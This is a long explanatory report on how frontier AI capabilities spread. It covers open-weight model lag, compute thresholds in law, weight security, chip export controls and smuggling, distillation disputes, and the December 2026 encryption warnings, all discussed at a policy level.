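Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on a single high-end gaming card costing under $2,500 with the best models overall. The small models matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. In July 2025, for instance, an LG model with 32 billion weights scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024.

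The data end in August 2025, so the lag may have changed since. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, which would make the lag in ordinary use longer than measured. By comparison, open-weight models of any size have trailed closed ones by an average of four months in Epoch AI's 2026 data.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes from the gaming-card result that any new frontier capability will probably be widely available without restrictions in less than a year. This prediction depends on companies continuing to publish model weights. LG trained its model on far more hardware than a gaming card, so a limit on training or publication could still have kept the model off home computers.

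### Laws with thresholds in FLOP

Some laws use training compute to decide which models they cover. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

As efficiency improves, a fixed threshold covers fewer of the capabilities it originally covered. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will fit under the European threshold in about two years if the compute it needs falls threefold a year, or in ten months if it falls 16-fold a year. Meanwhile, developers with growing budgets will train more models above the threshold, including some no longer close to the frontier.

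Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in a 2024 essay that such thresholds were shortsighted and would probably fail to reduce risk. She pointed to small models that outperform much larger ones from a year or two earlier, and to the gains from post-training. She thought the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too quickly for one number to capture. She preferred thresholds that change as the field does, combined with other measures of risk.

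Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds in another 2024 paper. They agreed that training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and should not by itself decide which safeguards a model needs, but they wanted regulators to use it as a first filter to identify models that need closer scrutiny. Developers can estimate a training run's compute before it starts, whereas they can't test capabilities until there is a model to test. Outsiders can also check the compute figure, and models trained with more compute tend to be more capable.

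Despite Hooker's criticism, a compute threshold still works fairly well for identifying frontier models, because new capabilities are still most likely to appear in the largest training runs. The threshold needs regular updating, and the European Commission has the power to change its own. A threshold works much less well for permanently restricting a particular capability. To keep covering the same capability for five years, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10^22 if the compute required fell 3× a year, or to 10^20 if it fell 10× a year. One H100-class chip can do 10^20 operations in about three days. Efficiency may not improve that far at such small scales, but a regulator who tried to keep lowering the threshold to match would soon be inspecting ordinary businesses and universities.

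### Restricting research as well as chips

MIRI researchers proposed a way to stop this erosion in November 2025. Their draft international agreement, which the United States and China would lead, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, including work on more efficient training. If the agreement capped only compute, then by their colleague's median estimate, developers under the cap could reach capabilities that now take 5 × 10^26 FLOP after 2.2 years, so a lasting halt would have to slow the research too.

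Ideas, however, are the easiest things to copy. The Chinchilla result, for example, is that developers should increase the weights and the training text in equal proportion. Thousands of researchers could remember that and take it to a new employer, so a leak would be very likely. Inspectors would struggle to tell forbidden research from permitted work on cheaper or safer software. In the United States, a ban on publishing code would also face the First Amendment arguments that succeeded on appeal in Junger's encryption case.

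The objection is strongest for methods that researchers have already published. New methods may be easier to delay, because finding them takes compute. According to Epoch AI, media reports suggest that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving customers. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, written by a University of Chicago team and published by Epoch AI, found that the largest past advances took large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Many ideas that look good in small tests fail in large ones, so a researcher with a few chips may not be able to tell which will work at scale.

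If that pattern holds, a cap on compute would slow algorithm research without anyone having to police ideas, and a separate research ban would add less than MIRI hopes. But a cap would also give researchers a strong reason to look for methods that work without large clusters. They had little reason to do so in the period the pattern comes from, when they could use large clusters.

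## Release records: how soon open-weight models match closed ones

A developer with a more efficient training method still has to train a model, but someone who downloads an open-weight model does not. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied for access. About a week later somebody posted them as a torrent, and anyone could download them without applying. That July, Meta itself published the weights of Llama 2. In both cases Meta permanently lost control of the copies.

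According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, a developer who publishes weights also loses the ability to watch for misuse and ban users. The institute lists benefits too. For example, a hospital can use an open-weight model without sending patients' data to another company, and the developer can't change or discontinue the hospital's copy. Some safety research also requires access to the weights.

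### Running a downloaded model

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the investor Tunguz. At 4 bits per weight, they take up 1.4 terabytes. A model answers quickly only if its weights are in the chips' own memory, and an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone require 18 of them. The same weights would require 44 top gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each. Storing each weight in 16 bits would preserve more accuracy but require 70 H100s.

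Each conversation needs memory too, because the model stores intermediate results for the text so far instead of recalculating them. If a long conversation takes 5 gigabytes, the 40 gigabytes left over across eighteen chips are enough for eight. A thousand simultaneous conversations would need another 62 chips for memory alone, and probably more to answer everyone at a reasonable speed.

Two servers, each with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, could hold the model comfortably. At the mid-2026 price of about $50 an hour per server, renting both would cost about $2,400 a day, or $880,000 a year. A criminal group could afford to rent them for a week.

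Many users rent access from a hosting company instead. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that one host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. Because a host shares its chips among many customers, each pays little. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt at a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's closed models. It cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models.

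Hosting companies can limit access to a model by checking customers and refusing service, but a user they turn away can still rent or buy chips and run the same weights.

### Measuring the lag

The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, at first found an average lag of three months and now gives four months for the period since January 2026. The gap in index points was about equal to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the lag had grown slightly since October 2025.

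AISI measured hacking ability in two ways. In one test, each model got five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The other put models in simulated computer networks, including one where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models of February 2026 on the short tasks. In the simulated networks, it only matched a model from November 2025.

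In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he found the first day the public could use a closed model that scored at least as high.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | Index of many benchmarks | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Same index | 4 months on average |
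| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber tests | 6–10 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | Short cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4–7 months |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 | Progress index | 93 days |
| Raschka, Amazon Ergo on 3 December 2026 | Progress index | 177 days |

Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model of any country on that date, and Ergo was the best American one.

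The estimates don't agree on a trend. Epoch AI's index shows the lag growing slightly, while AISI's cyber tests show it shrinking. Raschka's figures for the day of release go up and down. They were 71 days for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. In 2026, they were 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Ergo.

Cloutier and colleagues think the lag moves in cycles. A leading company finds a new approach, such as training models to reason, and pulls ahead until others work out how to copy it. They divide the history of language models into three eras and find that open-weight models took half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. The cycle is plausible, but three eras give only two comparisons, which is too few to forecast the lag in the next era.

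### Why the real gap may be longer

Measuring the lag on release day shows open-weight models at their best. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and its lag then grew by a day every day. If a better open-weight model came out 90 days later, the lag would average 109 days over that period and reach 154 just before the new release.

All these estimates also measure capabilities that open-weight models have already matched. In June 2026, yaroslavvb calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2, which scored 51, was 3.4 months behind the first closed model to reach that score. The best closed model by then scored 60, and nobody could know how long an open-weight model would take to match it.

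In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking capability that AISI had seen. The models that GLM-5.2 matched were older. In July AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it "significantly below" the newest closed models, though The Decoder reports that it beat GLM-5.2. Open-weight models trailed the February models by four to seven months, but that lag may not hold for the April ones.

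Benchmarks can also overstate the abilities of later models, because developers may tune models to well-known tests or accidentally train them on the questions. Long tasks are harder to prepare for, and GLM-5.2's larger lag in the simulated networks is consistent with this. But AISI considers that result weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks. AISI also made no special effort to draw out the open-weight models' best performance, so its tests may slightly underrate them.

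Closed companies also finish models before they release them, so a capability exists for some time before customers can use it. A government that learns about the capability early has more time to prepare.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Because people can remove the safeguards on models they download, researchers have tried to make models that never learn certain dangerous facts. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They searched the training documents for terms linked to hazardous biology, then used a small language model to choose which of the matching documents to remove. The filtering added less than 1% to the training compute.

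The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered model on questions about hazardous biology, but about as well on other subjects. The filtering also withstood the researchers' attempts to teach the models the missing material with up to 300 million tokens of text. Earlier safeguards had failed after less than a tenth as much retraining.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, so connecting a model to a search engine might undo the filtering. Kimi K3 is also about 400 times larger than the models in the study, and a larger model may be better at working out missing facts from related ones. Filtering is better suited to specialised facts that most users never need than to hacking, because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same knowledge as finding one to exploit. It also works only if the developer chooses to filter before training,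 so it can't change the models people already have.

### Stolen weights

A closed model stays closed only as long as nobody steals its weights. A 2024 RAND study listed 38 ways to attack a developer's protections and proposed five levels of security. It concluded that no developer could yet withstand attacks by the most capable governments, and that building the security to do so would take years and government help.

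The size of the weights makes them somewhat easier to guard. If a developer limited outgoing data from its servers to one megabyte a second, a thief would need 16 days to copy 1.4 terabytes. The limit would not stop an employee from carrying out a drive, or a rival from distilling the model through its public service. A thief may also have good reason to keep the weights secret, as a government would if it wanted an advantage over others. Theft may therefore give a capability to only one more holder, rather than to everyone with enough chips, as publication does.

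### Proposals to restrict publication

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the US President, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify stopping developers from publishing powerful models, but might later. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the harm people could do with it beyond what they can already do with closed models, search engines and textbooks.

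Other proposals have been more selective. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of AI technology from China. Critics said the bill would make it a crime to download DeepSeek's models. Several American states acted more narrowly and banned DeepSeek's app from government devices. These bans are easy to enforce because the states control the devices, but everyone else can still use the model.

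Many companies and researchers oppose limits on publication. In a 2023 statement that Mozilla organised, they argued that open models let outsiders find flaws and that they keep a few companies from controlling the technology. The signatories included people whose businesses depend on open models. The argument about finding flaws is sound when a later version can fix them, but it is weaker when the danger is what the model can do, because people who already have copies can keep using them.

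China has encouraged the publication of model weights. Its July 2025 plan for global AI governance supported open-source communities and the sharing of technology across borders. Publishing also helps Chinese companies win foreign customers who would hesitate to send data to a server in China. But a Chinese safety framework of September 2025 listed misuse of open models among its concerns, so Beijing could change its position if it came to see these models as a threat at home.

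By Raschka's figures, an American ban on publishing model weights would not have changed the overall lag on 3 December 2026, because the best open-weight model was Chinese. Without any Chinese models, the lag would have been 177 days instead of 93. Chinese restraint would therefore have added about 12 weeks to the lag on that date, if American developers had still released the same models. They might not have, since they can learn from published Chinese models and have to compete with them.

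An agreement between the two countries would do more, but it would have to include every other country with a capable developer. It could also restrict only future models, and people would keep improving the ones already published.

### Whether weights are speech

An American ban would also face a First Amendment challenge. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in a 2024 article that the reasoning in the appeals ruling for Junger, which protected source code, does not give developers a general right to distribute weights. People write and read source code, but training produces the weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an explanation.

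A publisher could reply that researchers study weights to learn how models work, and that sharing them is a normal part of scientific exchange. In 2011 the Supreme Court also treated creating and sharing information as speech in a case about pharmacy records, which are no more expressive than a list of weights. A rule that required permission before publication would be especially vulnerable, because American courts are most suspicious of restrictions that stop speech in advance. The judges who ruled for Bernstein objected to the licensing scheme in his case partly for that reason.

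Even if weights count as speech, a narrow restriction on publishing them might survive a court challenge. When an appeals court upheld the order against posting DeCSS in 2001, it accepted that computer code was speech but held that the order targeted what the program did, unlocking films, rather than any idea it expressed. A government could defend a ban on publishing a model with dangerous abilities in the same way. It would need evidence that the model had those abilities, so a rule based on test results would be easier to defend than one that covers every large model.

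### Using the time before a capability spreads

Toner expects containment to become more intrusive as a capability gets cheaper to match, so she would rather use the adaptation buffer. She wants governments to find out early what the leading models can do, estimate how soon others will catch up, and strengthen defences before then.

Suppose defenders need 12 months to repair a weakness, and open-weight models can exploit it four months after closed ones. The public is then exposed for eight months. If developers warn defenders six months before releasing the closed model, the exposure falls to two months. Delaying the open-weight model by six months would have the same effect, but every capable developer in the world would have to comply, while only the first developer to reach the capability has to give a warning.

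AISI describes the lag similarly, as "preparation time" in which defenders can use closed models that attackers can't yet run without safeguards. The time is useful only if defenders have access to those models and the money to act on what they find, and many hospitals and small towns have neither. A warning can also leak and give attackers a head start.

Kapoor and Narayanan put more weight on resilience, the ability of institutions to prevent or absorb harm whoever has the technology. They argue that nonproliferation can make society more fragile. If only a few companies may offer powerful models, everyone depends on the same few systems, and one failure can affect everyone. Nonproliferation also limits defenders' access to good tools. They prefer to put defences at the points an attack has to pass through. For example, email filters and browser warnings stop many phishing attempts, whether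 a person or a model wrote the messages.

Their case is strongest in computer security, where defenders can use the same tools to find flaws first. But this defence depends on people installing the fixes, and attackers can study a published fix to learn how to break into machines that don't have it yet. The case is weaker for a harm that spreads before anyone can respond. A society can recover from many frauds while it improves its filters, but it might not recover from an engineered virus. Even there, DNA screening and stockpiles of protective equipment would help, including against attackers who use no AI.

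Resilience also takes time to build, so there is still a case for delay. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the extra months justify the harm to competition and openness. A three-month delay may be worthwhile if a repair is nearly finished, but not if nobody has started work on it.

### The December 2026 encryption warnings

In December 2026 the American government urged a large upgrade in encryption, although it said there was still no widespread danger. Most websites use RSA or a newer method based on elliptic curves to agree on keys. Quantum computers use quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster than ordinary computers can. A large enough one could break both methods, but nobody has built one. Post-quantum encryption runs on ordinary computers but relies on mathematical problems that should be hard even for a quantum computer.

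On 2 December the NSA and two other federal agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use. They did not name the systems. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies said the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". The Blaze's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026) quotes them as calling "widespread use" of advanced AI capabilities "inevitable", including by criminals and foreign adversaries. They wanted to strengthen the country's systems to deal with that.

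The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. In its guidance, the NSA tells them to find and remove several methods that the government has not approved, but does not say that anyone has broken them. It suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap where an upgrade will take longer. The same day, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle urged organisations to move "as soon as possible", in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*.

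Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, went further than the joint statement, saying he had been briefed but could not give details. Windows Central's *Do not ignore this. This is no longer a drill* quotes him as saying "we have time before any potential techniques are released". A few organisations knew of a discovery, expected the capability to spread and asked everyone else to prepare. This is close to Toner's idea of a buffer, although neither the agencies nor the companies used her term.

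Two days earlier, Anthropic had reported that its unreleased models had found a way for a quantum computer to attack some of the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. The company said the method had no practical consequences for current systems and was much slower than known attacks at real key sizes, according to ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026). Anthropic had shared the work with outside cryptographers two weeks before publishing it. They agreed that it fell far short of breaking the standards and recommended continuing the move to post-quantum encryption, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

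Matishak and Martin could not establish whether the agencies were referring to Anthropic's result. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to*, treats the episode mostly as hype and thinks there is plenty of time to upgrade. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said they had seen no evidence of AI cracking modern encryption, but they still advised businesses to move quickly. Since the agencies and companies kept the details secret, outsiders can't judge how urgent the danger is.

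Federal agencies have until the end of 2030 to upgrade how their most important systems agree on keys, until the end of 2031 to upgrade their digital signatures, and until 2035 for most of the rest, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. The first deadline was 49 months away, about 12 times Epoch AI's estimate of the open-weight lag. The two periods aren't directly comparable, because an open-weight model could match a closed one on benchmarks without rediscovering a particular attack. But someone could also steal or leak a written description of the attack without having the model.

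The NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted messages now to read later, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. New encryption protects only what people send after they install it, so it can't protect messages that have already been collected. The cryptographers who reviewed Anthropic's work also want designers to make encryption methods easy to replace, so that the next change doesn't take as long.

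## Policy shocks: what followed restrictions on AI chips and models

Release dates show how far open-weight models trail closed ones, but not whether any government rule lengthened the gap. One way to look for such an effect is to compare what happened before and after each restriction. The United States has restricted the sale of AI chips to China since October 2022. It later restricted the renting of those chips in other countries and, for a time in 2026, foreigners' use of two American models. American developers have also tried to stop rivals from training on their models' answers.

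These comparisons are weaker than the best anti-piracy studies. Economists could compare Sweden with Norway, but they have no similar country without chip controls to compare with China. Chips, budgets and training methods were also changing quickly, and several of the restrictions overlapped.

### Chip exports since 2022

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and a year later it tightened the rules. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with them. In April 2025 the department restricted the H20 too, but by then Chinese buyers had imported almost $18 billion worth. The department lifted that restriction in July, but the Chinese government then limited H20 imports.

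In January 2026 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed course again. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in the Federal Register, set conditions for licensing some advanced chips for sale to China. One condition is that shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of its shipments to American customers. The number of chips that reached China legally therefore depended on several reversals in Washington and one in Beijing, and a before-and-after count can't separate their effects.

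Illegal shipments are harder to count. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, predicted that Chinese buyers could smuggle in thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that around 140,000 were smuggled in 2024, though the number could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

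Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had left the legal supply chain by the end of 2025. This figure combines two estimates. The first starts with indictments and news investigations, which allege that the equivalent of nearly 300,000 H100s was diverted. Epoch AI lowered this number to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to allow for undetected shipments, and got about 530,000. The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the amount each probably sold, which gives about 700,000.

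| Estimate | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | Both years, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| ChinaTalk | Took CNAS's figure | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The three estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk's analyst started from CNAS's number and Epoch AI borrowed from CNAS's method to count sellers. Epoch AI's result also depends on how much of the trade investigators and journalists have detected. It puts that share at 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Before other adjustments, 300,000 alleged chips would mean a total of 375,000 if 80% of the trade had been detected, or 3 million if 10% had.

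Separate evidence from customs records is consistent with smuggling on the scale of the estimates. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. However, not every server contains AI chips, and two countries' trade figures can differ for innocent reasons.

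The controls did not keep advanced chips out of China. By Epoch AI's central estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of the country's AI computing power at the end of 2025. They made up about 3% of the world's total, roughly as much as the American company xAI had. These figures imply that China had about a tenth of the world's AI computing power. It would probably have had more without the controls, but nobody can measure how much.

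Smuggled chips also cost more. In one case on Epoch AI's list, servers with a manufacturer's price of about $50 million sold for $103 million, and in another, servers priced at $180 million sold for $230 million. These markups are small compared with the roughly fifteenfold rise in the price of pure methamphetamine during the 1995 shock. But that price returned to normal within four months, while chip buyers were still paying extra nearly two years after the controls began.

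Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* cites a Financial Times finding that smugglers made these sales in the three months after the April 2025 restrictions. This doesn't show that the restrictions increased smuggling, because there is no figure for the three months before. However, Epoch AI thinks the restrictions gave buyers a stronger reason to use the black market.

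Smugglers could make large profits with little risk. CNAS estimated that they had made about $140 million in profit from three reported deals, when BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce export controls. Prosecutions have since increased. The government says it has charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

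### Megaspeed

Two cases account for almost 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of diversion allegations. In one, American prosecutors accused employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by late 2025, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI counts the other 50,000, mostly recent models and equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, as possibly diverted.

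Missing chips don't prove smuggling. Megaspeed says it obeys the export rules, and in December 2025 Nvidia said its own review found no evidence of diversion, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. If Megaspeed is right, the alleged total falls by about 40%.

The investigation has been slow. The Commerce Department opened it in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed that June. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the same month. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* reports that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for another eight months. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission to ship to Megaspeed. The Commerce and Justice Departments confirmed a criminal investigation on 16 November 2026, according to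 Asianet Newsable's *US Launches Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Exports*, but announced no charges.

Much of Megaspeed's known business did not require chips to enter China. Its largest customer was reportedly the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which could use computers in other countries over the internet. Such arrangements were generally legal at the time, and none of the three smuggling estimates includes them.

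### The move to Huawei chips

Export controls can also encourage the restricted country to make its own chips. But CNAS found that only two of 22 notable AI models developed entirely in China by 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (August 2025) reported that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train its next model on Huawei's processors.

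Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* gives two reasons for such difficulties. American restrictions on chipmaking equipment make it expensive for China to mass-produce chips, and the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years but to train on Chinese ones, at extra cost, when they have to.

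DeepSeek is now moving its software to Huawei's chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, compared with 35,000 trillion for Nvidia's Rubin, so matching one Rubin by this measure would take about 17 Huawei chips. The Huawei chip also has half as much memory and moves data to and from it about a fifth as fast. These are maximum speeds, and training often uses more precise numbers, so the difference in practice could be larger or smaller.

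American policy does not explain the whole shift. Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips, and Beijing warned companies against buying the H20 while Nvidia was allowed to sell it. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that a better test is how well Chinese models perform when trained entirely on Chinese chips. He expects the gap with leading American models to widen in the near term, but thinks the change could eventually make China less vulnerable to restrictions. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be critical for finding out whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs.

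### Renting chips abroad

The rule that closed the rental route took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said it was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing chip controls. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other countries. Data centres that work together over a network count as one.

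The threshold is 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance". A chip's total is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it has about 16,000 units, and the threshold equals about 750 H100s.

At 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s could do about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in 100 days. That is five times the compute needed to train Covenant-72B, but about one two-hundredth of the compute used in the 145,000-chip training run. The rule therefore allows much ordinary research and small models while restricting flagship ones. But it will need updating. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 145,000 chips to train today would fit under the threshold in about 2.3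 years.

The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies. It also cancels most of a January 2025 rule, including an export category for AI model weights. The government had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the January rule.

A week after the new rule took effect, Reuters reported delays at two Chinese developers (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, carried by The Business Times). Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but had not done so. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. Its next flagship model, Kimi K4, might not come out until around mid-2027.

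Neither company had confirmed any of this. The information came from unnamed people familiar with the companies' plans, who described a missed date, gave reasons for it and predicted later delays. Only the missed date had already happened, and even that is slightly unclear, because one source said Z.ai had hoped to release the model by the end of the year.

The new rule can explain little of GLM-5.5's missed November date. A developer planning a November release would have done most of the training before the 19th, and one source partly blamed measures that American companies had taken against distillation. The same source thought the rule could push the release into early 2027 or later. Z.ai did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. It has 750 billion weights, and Z.ai claims that a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion.

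Moonshot's warning also depends on licensing decisions that BIS has not yet made. Data centres already serving Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and BIS will decide each application separately. Some of these data centres may continue to serve Moonshot. The company is also looking for computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

Some businesses reacted before the deadline. Moonshot reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre, and Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to four South-East Asian countries. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report that the region had spare computing capacity. These are early signs that the rule, or the fear of it, was restricting supply. They don't yet show that any Chinese model was worse or released later because of it.

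Benchmark scores won't settle the question quickly either. Tom's Hardware forecasts that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. However, recent changes to the tests in one index it uses lowered Chinese models' scores, so part of any apparent gap would come from the new tests. Release dates in 2027 will be better evidence, especially if Moonshot, which relies heavily on overseas data centres, slows down more than developers that have already adapted to Chinese chips.

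### Distillation and the attempts to stop it

Distilling a closed model means training a new model on its answers. This passes on skills that show up in the answers, such as solving a mathematical problem or repairing a program. It can also pass on some of the reasoning behind the answers if the new model's developer can see it. Distillation doesn't transfer the closed model's weights or replace the new model's main training.

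American companies have accused Chinese competitors of distilling their models on a large scale. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation campaigns, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

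At 1,000 tokens each, 200 million exchanges would total 200 billion tokens. That is about 13 times as much text as Covenant-72B's developers used to turn it into a chatbot, but less than a fifth of what they used in its main training. The average length is a guess, and the exchanges were divided among several companies. Even so, the reported volume could be very useful for post-training, though it would be far too small to train a large model from scratch.

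Moonshot has repeatedly rejected the accusations and says that Kimi K3 improved because of changes to the model's design, according to cash.ch's *US-Embargo wirft China bei KI-Entwicklung offenbar zurück*. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters. The accusers compete with these companies, and outsiders can't check how the accusers decided who was behind the exchanges. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese scientific publications, patents, company documents and job advertisements and concluded that Chinese models were learning from American models' answers, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*. These findings make the general practice hard to dispute, but they don't show how much any particular model gained from it.

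The American companies have responded by blocking suspicious accounts and hiding more of their models' reasoning. Reuters' sources said these measures had slowed both Z.ai and Moonshot. They also said Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta because it could no longer easily get data from Anthropic and OpenAI. That doesn't strictly contradict Moonshot's denial, which was about what made Kimi K3 better.

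If the sources are right, the result resembles what happened when the German piracy site kino.to was shut down and its users moved to other sites. A developer needs only one good model that it can still query, so two companies' defences have limited effect if other companies are less strict. But the other models may be worse, and switching takes time.

Chan thinks defences against distillation will have an effect sooner than limits on overseas computing, because distillation helps mostly with updates to existing models, while flagship models need large training runs. If the defences matter most, then, the smaller updates should come out later or improve less. If computing power is the main constraint, developers should keep updating their existing models while their next flagships fall behind. GLM-5.4 came out while GLM-5.5 was late, which looks more like a shortage of computing power, but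 one source blamed distillation defences for part of the delay.

### Two models switched off

Models that run on an American company's servers are much easier for the American government to restrict. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The government treated using a model on Anthropic's servers as an export, even though no file left the company. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic turned off both models for all its customers worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality in real time.

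Soon afterwards, OpenAI agreed to let the government approve each customer for its new GPT-5.6 model, according to the newspaper Dawn. The shutdown of Anthropic's models didn't last, and by late November Tom's Hardware was describing a later version, Fable 5.2, as the leading publicly available model.

Dawn reports that the episode made some customers more interested in open-weight models, which nobody could take away. The founder of a music company called losing Fable "a powerful moment" for seeing open models as an alternative. Dawn also reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models, fell from 55% to 33% between January and June.

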